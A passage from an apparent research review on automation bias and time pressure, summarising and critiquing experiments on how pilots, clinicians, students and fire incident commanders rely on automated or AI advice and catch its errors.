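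However, a command post has more than one person in it. London Fire Brigade's drones have a camera operator as well as a pilot, and an operator who only watches the picture resembles the people who monitored only the engine gauges and caught nearly every failure. But the students at the radar screen had no other job either, and after almost two hours they missed about a quarter of the conflicts, with or without the aid. The operator also has to get the commander's attention over the same radio that everyone else is using.

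## Automation bias: putting the machine's answer in place of one's own assessment

A commander who watches a feed closely can still show automation bias by relying on the feed when other evidence would have led to a different conclusion. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) defined it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

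Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, detection software misses a hotspot on a warehouse roof, so nobody looks for one, and a crew goes to work under a smouldering beam. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, a map marks a hot-water tank in a back bedroom as a victim, and the commander sends the search crew there, although a neighbour has just said that the family sleeps at the front.

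Automation bias and complacency overlap most in omission errors, since someone who has stopped watching the roof will also miss the hotspot. Poor monitoring less obviously explains commission errors, because the machine has drawn the person's attention to what they get wrong. For example, when Bahner and colleagues included faults that the automation missed in training, trainees later made fewer omission errors but not fewer commission errors.

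### A false fire warning

Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. In one event the automation falsely warned of an engine fire, and every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered other signs of a fire, although there had been none.

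The shutdown alone is weak evidence of over-reliance. An engine fire can destroy an aircraft, and airliners can fly with one engine stopped, so acting on an unconfirmed warning may be sound. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who believes that several signs agreed has no reason to look again and will tell everyone else that the fire is confirmed.

### What the aid gained and what it cost

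In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment comparing people with and without an automated aid, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

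Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directions.

Even so, the aid raised their overall scores. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The 6.0 in the last column follows by subtraction from the total.

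| Type of event | Number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct directions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong directions | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other twelve. They would have been better off without it if an error on those twelve did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on an ordinary event. At a fire, overlooking a casualty is far more than 1.8 times as bad as logging a message late. A fire service that judged its software by the overall score would overlook this difference in harm.

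A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so most students with the aid seem to have added little of their own. This was probably over-reliance, because checking took only a glance. They also gained nothing measurable from skipping the check, as their joystick tracking was no better than that of students without an aid.

### Unmarked cancers and wrong recommendations

Clinicians who screen mammograms sometimes use software that marks suspicious areas. In a 2004 experiment by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, clinicians detected 46% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark when they worked without it, but only 21% when they used it. The 46% rate suggests that many of these cancers were hard to see anyway, but the absence of marks seems to have made clinicians considerably more likely to miss them.

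In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) rejected complacency as the explanation for the harmful effects of software that marks possible cancers on images. The effects could occur even among clinicians who said they mistrusted the software. They suggested that a clinician might instead end the search early, or treat a missing mark as evidence that the patient is healthy, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention. The clinician might also become less cautious about borderline signs, and wait to see whether the software marks them before recalling the patient for tests. False alarms can cause even a clinician who doesn't rely on the software to miss a cancer, because explaining each one away takes time needed for the rest of the image.

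It is often reasonable to give some weight to a missing mark. Suppose one room in ten at a fire contains a casualty, and the software marks 90% of the casualties in its view and 2% of the empty rooms. If it marks nothing in a room it can see, the chance that someone is there falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But if a wall blocks the camera, the software marks nothing whether or not the room is occupied, so the chance stays at 10%. The two rooms look the same on the map, and a commander who treats both as almost certainly empty will eventually leave someone behind.

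Wrong recommendations have similarly reduced accuracy in simulated command tasks. In a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, the share of correct command decisions fell from 89% to 70% when the aid's advice was wrong. Manzey and colleagues report that the drop was greatest when the aid recommended a single best option, and that people given wrong advice did worse than people with no aid.

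Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their own life-support simulation. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 43% of students accepted the diagnosis if that was all the aid provided, 50% if it also recommended repairs, and 36% if it carried them out as well. With only 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between students with and without an aid was much clearer, since 13 of the 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly.

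### Why people accept a wrong answer

One explanation is that people are saving effort, much as they do when they shift attention away from a reliable machine. Some of Manzey and colleagues' results support this. When a fault was simple to confirm, students opened nearly 98% of the readings they needed, but for the most complicated faults they completed only about 91% of the steps. In Skitka's experiment, however, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as those without it and reported trying just as hard, so if they were saving effort, they did not notice it.

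Skitka devised a test that removed the effort of checking other sources. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. In 18 versions of the problem, they read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other sources, rather than because they discount what they see there.

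That conclusion goes a little too far. People in real emergencies rarely know exactly how reliable two competing sources are, while participants given a written problem have nothing else to attend to. If an unexplained map symbol seems more authoritative than a neighbour's shout, an experiment that prints a percentage beside each will not reveal it. The average also concealed two groups, one that leaned towards the computer and one towards the gauges.

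People may give machines too much authority without overestimating how reliable the machines are. The students in the main experiment accepted most of the aid's wrong directions, even though they thought it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%.

A third explanation is that people feel the machine shares responsibility for the task. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had noticed in themselves. The belief that the aid made them more accurate was almost as strongly related to their errors, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two beliefs. In a later experiment, sharing the monitoring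 with a human partner did not reduce either kind of error.

### Looking without seeing

None of these explanations fits the people who checked everything and still accepted the wrong answer. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading once the figures didn't fit, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

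In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have supported the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid's diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and that student could not clearly explain why.

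Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who made the error had opened all the contrary data. The researchers compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and fail to notice it. Like the pilots' memories of a fire, the three mistaken memories of the nitrogen flow fitted the machine's answer, though neither experiment can show whether people misread the evidence at the time or reconstructed it afterwards.

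For a fire service, this means that a record of what someone opened does not prove that they verified the machine's answer. A log might record that the commander enlarged the thermal image before sending a crew to the marked room, but not whether the commander assessed the shape or only confirmed that there was one. Asking the commander to describe the image, without mentioning the label, would be a better test.

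Incomplete checking and inattentive checking each account for roughly half of the errors in the life-support experiments, while deliberately overruling contrary evidence seems to be rare. But those experiments used trained students and unambiguous readings. A person who sees contrary evidence in a grainy thermal image can dismiss it much more easily.

### Newer experiments with AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI that helps to interpret images of tissue, describes a stricter measure of automation bias. The researcher asks for a person's own judgment first, then counts how often wrong advice changes a correct judgment to an incorrect one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway. The earlier experiment on cyberattack alerts used much the same approach. However, the measure requires people to form a judgment before they see the machine's, and a commander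 whose drone arrives before the first fire engine may never do so.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more experience and levelled off among those with the most. The evidence about real experts is limited, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works.

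Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

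The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public, and the survey of the public took place three years earlier. A gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but someone who scores 52% on questions with two possible answers is close to guessing and has good reason to take advice.

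Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include trials in which the person and the AI agreed, although the paper describes them as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 702 participants each completed five easier trials, and about 45% of trials came with AI advice, so there were roughly 1,580 easier trials with advice in total. The analysis covers almost the same number, 1,592. If it does include trials with agreement, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

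The comparison between AI and human advisers is more useful because it tests whether people accept advice more readily from a machine than from a person. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, while the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. What the researchers said about testing had a larger effect on the cadets, who changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to accept advice from a source that sounds competent.

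Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Its results again suggest that the bias arises partly because correcting the AI's mistakes takes effort.

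### Where the effect is small or absent

One experience of failure can greatly reduce commission errors. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 20.4% of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail once before. The number of correct diagnoses between the two failures, five or twenty, made no significant difference. The students' trust recovered slowly after the early failure, but they continued to check the aid's diagnoses almost completely.

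The type of participant may matter even more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that give reasons for their output. Nine found automation bias. The four that found none had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found it under similar conditions reported much weaker evidence. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and usually earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the AI's answer may have been a sensible way for them to get through the job.

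This is a serious objection to applying the student experiments directly to incident commanders, who know their work and are accountable for the result. But we can learn little about the size of an effect by counting studies, and small studies of experts can easily miss a moderate effect. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the clinicians who overlooked unmarked cancers were also experts, and their tasks were much like those they did every day.

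## What time pressure does to checking

Theories of automation bias generally predict that people rely on machines more when they are short of time, because they have less time to check them. Experiments only partly support this prediction. Hurried people do look at less evidence, but some studies found that they didn't rely on the machine more, and in others relying on it more improved their results.

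### How haste could reduce checking

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list the usual ways of coping with a deadline. People work faster (acceleration), concentrate on the information that seems most important (filtering) and ignore some information altogether (omission). They may also stick to one familiar method even when it works poorly.

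At the warehouse fire, a commander with ten minutes might compare the drone's map with a report from a crew at the back, then ask the site manager whether anyone was working at the loading dock. With two minutes, the commander may act on the map without waiting for the crew's report or asking the manager. The commander's attention narrows to the parts of the map that matter for the current plan, and the commander gives orders on less evidence. Because the map already shows an answer, the commander starts there and looks for a reason to change it.

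Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded several of these changes in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of baggage, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each image. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only the part under a small window they moved with the mouse, so the computer could log how much of the image they had searched. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

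Participants with 5 seconds searched faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% for those with 10 seconds. But they gave up sooner on bags with no weapon, and their overall accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 90.4%. Their attention also narrowed. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and participants with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. Those with 10 seconds did equally well wherever it was.

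Most of the lost accuracy came from missed weapons. Some of these misses may have been late answers, which the experimenters counted as "no weapon". Even so, the search records show that hurried participants decided a bag was safe on less evidence. Commanders could make the same mistake when looking for casualties, because someone has to decide when to stop searching if nobody has been found.

Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that the shorter deadline made people depend more on the aid. People searched less carefully when rushed, whether or not they had the aid.

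### Do hurried people follow the machine more?

In experiments with simulated drones, reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure were more likely to follow the aid than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations.

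People who rely on an automated aid under time pressure can keep relying on it after the pressure is gone. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) tested 72 students in two sessions of target detection with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been hurried in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule it. This worked well for them because the aid was so accurate. A commander who learns to accept a sensor feed at fast-moving incidents might also keep accepting it at a slow one, in conditions where it is less reliable.

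Boussemart and colleagues tested a longer task, in which 16 people, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or use a program that produced a workable plan, though usually not the best one. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the program more often were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Some of the extra use may have come from having to make a second plan rather than from haste.

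Performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario let the program make a plan, then improved it by changing a pair of missiles. But several others said afterwards that they should have used the program when the orders changed and had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Haste can therefore also cause under-reliance, at least when using the machine is an extra step to remember. A commander can easily follow a drone video already playing on the tablet, but has to remember to ask for a second flight around the back.

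The participants most like commanders were 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave them 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with and without advice from an AI. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% where it posed a moral dilemma. The researchers reported no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these decisions.

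The deadline and the AI did both affect how responsible participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility was 70.8 with the short deadline and 73.3 with the long one, and 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the deadline's effect as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. That goes beyond the evidence, because people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision without having deferred to a machine. The attack rates don't show whether participants deferred to the AI either, because the total may stay the same if wrong advice prompts some attacks and prevents others.

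### When following the machine more helps

In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the additional dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was poor. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very good aid and so did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice's own experiment showed that this benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people can spot an easy target quickly without help.

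A simple calculation shows how the same change in behaviour can help or harm. Suppose a person accepts the aid's answer without looking in some cases and ignores the aid in the rest. Then:

overall accuracy = (share accepted × aid's reliability) + (share judged alone × person's own accuracy)

Suppose that an unhurried person accepts 30% of the aid's answers and judges the rest alone, getting 85% of those right. In a hurry, the same person accepts 70% and gets only 75% of the rest right. The table gives the results for a good aid and a poor one, assuming that the person's own judgment is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong.

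| Result | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy with an aid that is right 95% of the time | 88% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy with an aid that is right 65% of the time | 79% | 68% |
| Share of either aid's errors that the person avoids | 60% | 23% |

With the good aid, haste slightly improves overall accuracy even though the person catches far fewer of the aid's errors. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report that time pressure helped and would miss the serious harm to error detection. In 1,000 cases, the good aid would make 50 errors, of which the unhurried person would accept about 20 and the hurried person about 39. At a fire, those accepted errors could matter more than the gain in accuracy, because some could be casualties the software had missed.

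The calculation also shows that it is reasonable to rely somewhat more on the machine in a hurry, because hurrying worsens a person's judgment but doesn't make the machine less accurate.

In Berlin, Manzey and colleagues found less benefit from time pressure than Rice and colleagues did. In two experiments, people screened baggage X-rays with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. Everyone had 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 seconds for others. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

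Later papers cite these experiments for opposite conclusions. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites them as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues cite them as a sign that haste may increase over-reliance. Both readings are possible because the main results concern accuracy. A hurried team's accuracy can fall because the person followed bad advice, rejected good advice or saw less.

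Rieger and colleagues suggested reasons why their baggage experiment gave different results from the drone studies. The drone studies had imposed much harsher deadlines, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The aid in their Berlin experiment was also no better than its users, who were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, so they had good reason not to rely on it. But this second reason can't explain the results of the other two baggage experiments, because one of the aids in them was highly reliable.

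A highly reliable aid can protect people from the effects of time pressure even when they don't use it as well as they could. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people without an aid worse at telling whether a target was there, but it did not harm the performance of those with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests they accepted some of its answers without checking thoroughly. People with the aid still performed worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

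People therefore seem to check a very good aid too little to catch its errors, yet still overrule it too often. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 127 people, who used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

### Catching the machine's errors

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose the best of several uncrewed vehicles for a mission by accepting or rejecting an automated aid's advice. Participants had 12 seconds for some decisions and 25 seconds for others. With the shorter deadline, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Salatino and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, report that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had less time.

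Some participants also saw more of the information behind the aid's advice. This helped them use the advice accurately but did not cancel the effect of the deadline. People still have to read and think about an explanation, which is also harder to do in a hurry.

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both sessions, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

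The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Among these errors, the hurried estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for the unhurried ones. Errors varied so much within these small groups that this gap could easily be due to chance.

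There is stronger evidence that the experts gave the AI's figure more weight when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. This measure is flawed because it also counts a move away from the AI's estimate as a response to it. However, in a separate statistical model, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

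This shift was at least partly sensible. Without the AI, the experts' average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown, so their own first estimates deserved less weight. With the AI, their average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, lower than when they worked alone with no countdown. The study therefore provides evidence of greater reliance, better average accuracy and possibly worse mistakes when the AI misled people.

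### Advice before or after a first look

Manzey and colleagues' two baggage experiments differed in when the aid gave its advice. In the first, people with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. In the second, they inspected the image first and saw the advice before making their final decision. Time pressure still reduced the performance of people who worked alone, but not of those with an aid, even the less reliable one.

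One likely reason is that people who have already looked can compare their own answer with the machine's. If the two agree, they can move on, and if they disagree, they know where a second look might help. People who see the machine's answer first may let it guide where they look and when they stop. But the evidence comes from comparing two experiments, and it concerns overall performance rather than how many of the aid's errors people caught. The experiment with letters in a medical image also suggests that a very reliable aid may by itself offset the effect of haste.

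A virtual-reality experiment offers further apparent support for a delay. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues had 17 people watch the view from a drone flying over a dimly lit landscape and decide, within about two and a half seconds, whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's verdict. In some blocks of trials the verdict appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

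When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the instant verdict and 61.1% with the delayed one. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and say the instant AI caused "blind compliance". But the instant AI was also less accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of reliability. Participants who complied blindly would also have been wrong every time the AI was, but those with the instant verdict were right about half the time. With the delayed AI, some participants may have made up their minds before the verdict appeared.

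Across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, accuracy averaged about 79% with the instant verdict and 87% with the delayed one, close to what each AI would have scored alone. A commander choosing between a quick, rough detection and a slower, more accurate one would have good reason to wait a second, but the experiment doesn't show that delaying the same detection would help.

Baker and colleagues also combined the answers of different participants to simulate teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight were right about 74% of the time with the instant verdict and 100% with the delayed one. The 100% figure is based on only about 15 wrong verdicts. Still, judging by the 74% figure, a group may gain little from extra members if one marker has influenced all of them.

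How much people rely on advice may depend on how often they see it as well as when. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier research in which people relied on AI help more when they received it only occasionally than when they always had it. If the same is true at incidents, a commander who gets drone video a few times a year might defer to it more than one who sees it on every shift, although frequent users also have more chances to become complacent.

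### Being held to account for speed

Commanders' priorities also depend on what they expect to answer for afterwards. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who expected to justify their response speed or their performance on a separate tracking task checked the aid's information least.

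People seem to put their effort into what they expect to be asked about, so accountability helps only if it covers checking. If a fire service reviews every slow decision but never asks how officers confirmed the fast ones, its commanders may learn to skip confirmation even when the incident allows time for it. This is an inference from studies of students.

Accountability imposed from outside may have less effect on professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing it did not significantly change airline pilots' performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

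Higher stakes can increase checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people again assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with an automated aid, and could pay to verify its advice with a calculator. When more money depended on a decision, they were more likely to pay for the check and to reject wrong advice. An emergency both raises the stakes and shortens the time available, so their effects on checking may partly offset each other.

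Pressure to perform well does not always have the same effect as a deadline. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with an AI's answer as a second opinion. Some earned a bonus for correct answers, some lost money for wrong ones, and some earned a bonus only if they were right within a time limit. Pressure made their use of the AI's advice more or less appropriate, depending on the conditions.

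### Seconds in the laboratory, minutes at an incident

Most of these experiments gave people between 2.5 and 25 seconds for a decision, and the longest gave them five minutes. A commander may have only seconds to stop a crew from entering a room, but usually has minutes to choose or change a plan. In the baggage experiment, five more seconds let people search more of the image, but a firefighter at a warehouse fire could not reach the loading dock in that time.

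In most of the laboratory tasks, participants checked by looking longer at an image already on the screen. At an incident, a useful check often means asking someone or sending someone to look, and the commander can start it early. A firefighter can walk round the warehouse while the crew lays out hose, so a two-minute check might delay the attack by only 30 seconds. None of the experiments tested whether hurried people remember to start a check in time, which may matter more at a fire than how fast they can examine a picture.

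Laboratory deadlines are also fixed and visible. According to the study of tissue experts, pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown. A commander has a similar queue of radio calls, requests and decisions, with no clock to show when the roof will fail. A commander who misjudges the urgency may skip a check that there was time to make, or keep checking for too long.

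Danger adds stress, which is different from time pressure. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) describes how high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions and so lead to poor choices about when to rely on a machine. A student who loses a few points when a countdown expires probably feels much less stress than a commander with a crew inside a burning building. But experienced commanders have practised deciding under that stress, and their intuition may be much better than a student's.

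## How incident commanders take in information, and how responders treat machine advice

Researchers have studied the intuition of fire commanders since the 1980s, through interviews, helmet cameras and training exercises, but nearly always without automation. Others have given machine advice to evacuees, call-takers and clinicians in emergency tasks. Few studies combine the two, so the effect of a misleading sensor feed on a commander has to be inferred from both kinds of research.

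### Recognising a familiar incident

Experienced commanders seldom choose between options. They notice a few cues, recognise a familiar kind of incident, and do what usually works for it. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision making. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, he and two colleagues developed the model in 1985, and its most important claim is that experience can make the first option that comes to mind a plausible one.

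In the original research, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed fireground commanders about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise, and examined 156 decisions. They found evidence in fewer than 12% of the decisions that the commander had compared two or more options. In more than 80%, the commander had recognized a familiar kind of situation and taken the action typical for it.

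These figures come from commanders' memories, and a commander who briefly weighed two plans may remember only the one they carried out. The figures also cover only how commanders made decisions and don't measure how often those decisions were right.

A commander who recognises a type of incident expects it to develop in a certain way, and can discover a mistake when it doesn't. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells a case from the same research. A crew entered a two-storey wooden house, found flames in a corner of the living room and sprayed them with water. The water had no effect, and a second attempt also failed. The lieutenant noticed that the room had become much hotter and quieter, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed a minute after the crew gathered outside.

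Someone watching that room on an ordinary video feed might have seen that the water had no effect, but would not have felt the heat, and could have noticed the quiet only if the feed carried sound. A commander who depends on a feed therefore has fewer chances to sense that something is wrong.

Recognition also depends on knowledge of similar incidents. CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, points out that major incidents are too rare and too different from one another for commanders to build up that knowledge from experience. Faulty feeds are probably too rare and varied as well. An officer who has fought house fires for 25 years may have seen a drone's picture mislead someone only once or twice, and may not recognise a misleading picture the next time.

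### From assessment straight to action

UK guidance describes a sequence in which commanders gather information, consider what to do, form a plan and carry it out. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used helmet-camera footage to compare this sequence with what commanders did at 33 real incidents, which ranged from those with little threat to life to major road accidents. The researchers classified the commanders' activity throughout each incident as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and then looked at which activity followed which.

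After assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight to action than to form an explicit plan. This was true even at the start of incidents, when one might expect the most planning.

*Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, a later paper by Cohen-Hatton and Honey, offers two explanations for why commanders tend to go from assessment to action without an explicit plan. The situation may trigger the action directly, through recognition or habit, or commanders may weigh up a plan without saying or doing anything that a camera would pick up. In three further experiments, commanders with standard training showed the same tendency in virtual reality, on a training ground and at a house fire lit for the purpose. An hour of different training made explicit plans more common.

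A misleading feed would cause different problems under the two explanations. If the cue triggers the action, a false detection could send a crew into a building before anyone questions it. If commanders plan silently, they may question the detection themselves, but nobody else can correct a plan the commander hasn't shared, not even a drone operator who knows that the image is four minutes old.

Going straight to action is often right. A commander who sees a child at a window and has a ladder on the engine doesn't need to compare alternatives.

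### How readily commanders accept information

Two commanders can know the same amount about a fire and still make opposite mistakes. Suppose each judges 12 true and 12 false statements about it. One rejects three true statements and accepts one false one, while the other rejects one true statement and accepts three false ones. Both make four mistakes, but the first is reluctant to accept information, which psychologists call a conservative bias, and the second accepts it too readily, which they call a liberal bias.

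Researchers at the University of Gloucestershire have measured this bias in firefighters for more than a decade. Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012), in *Fire alarm or false alarm?!*, tested 50 firefighters with a slide presentation of an incident and another 16 with a search of a smoke-filled training building in breathing apparatus. Both exercises produced a reluctant group and a ready group, and the two groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness. Only six of the 50 firefighters in the slide exercise showed no bias.

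The most relevant of these studies, *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias in High-Pressure Fire-Incident Training Command* (Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues, 2022), tested 19 UK incident commanders with an average of 24 years' experience. Each took command of a simulated school fire and, about a year later, a simulated fire in a care centre. Role players acted as police, parents and journalists, and added complications as the incident developed. The officers were under real pressure because the exercises were also professional assessments, and an officer who failed could lose a command role, part of their salary and a vehicle.

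Immediately after each exercise, the officers marked statements about it as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. One statement about the first exercise was that the initial report had listed six people as unaccounted for. The researchers calculated scores from −100 to 100 for knowledge, confidence and bias.

| Result | School fire | Care centre fire |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 12 of each | 14 of each |
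| Average knowledge score | 69.4 | 59.1 |
| Average confidence score | 71.8 | 76.6 |
| Commanders reluctant to accept information | 12 | 12 |
| Commanders who accepted it too readily | 7 | 6 |
| Commanders with no bias | 0 | 1 |

Commanders' confidence did not correlate significantly with their knowledge in either exercise. At the care centre fire, the commander with the highest knowledge score (92.9) had the lowest confidence score (33.3), while the one with the lowest knowledge score (19.4) scored 90.5 for confidence. Confidence was fairly consistent from one year to the next, but knowledge was not. A confident manner may therefore reflect an officer's disposition more than how well the officer understands the situation.

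Sallis and colleagues also concluded that commanders tend to keep the same bias under pressure. The correlation between the two exercises was 0.335 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The pattern looks weaker still in the published scores, where eleven of the 19 commanders leaned the same way both times, but about ten would have done so if the exercises had been unrelated. Of the seven who had accepted information too readily at the school fire, four were reluctant to accept it at the care centre.

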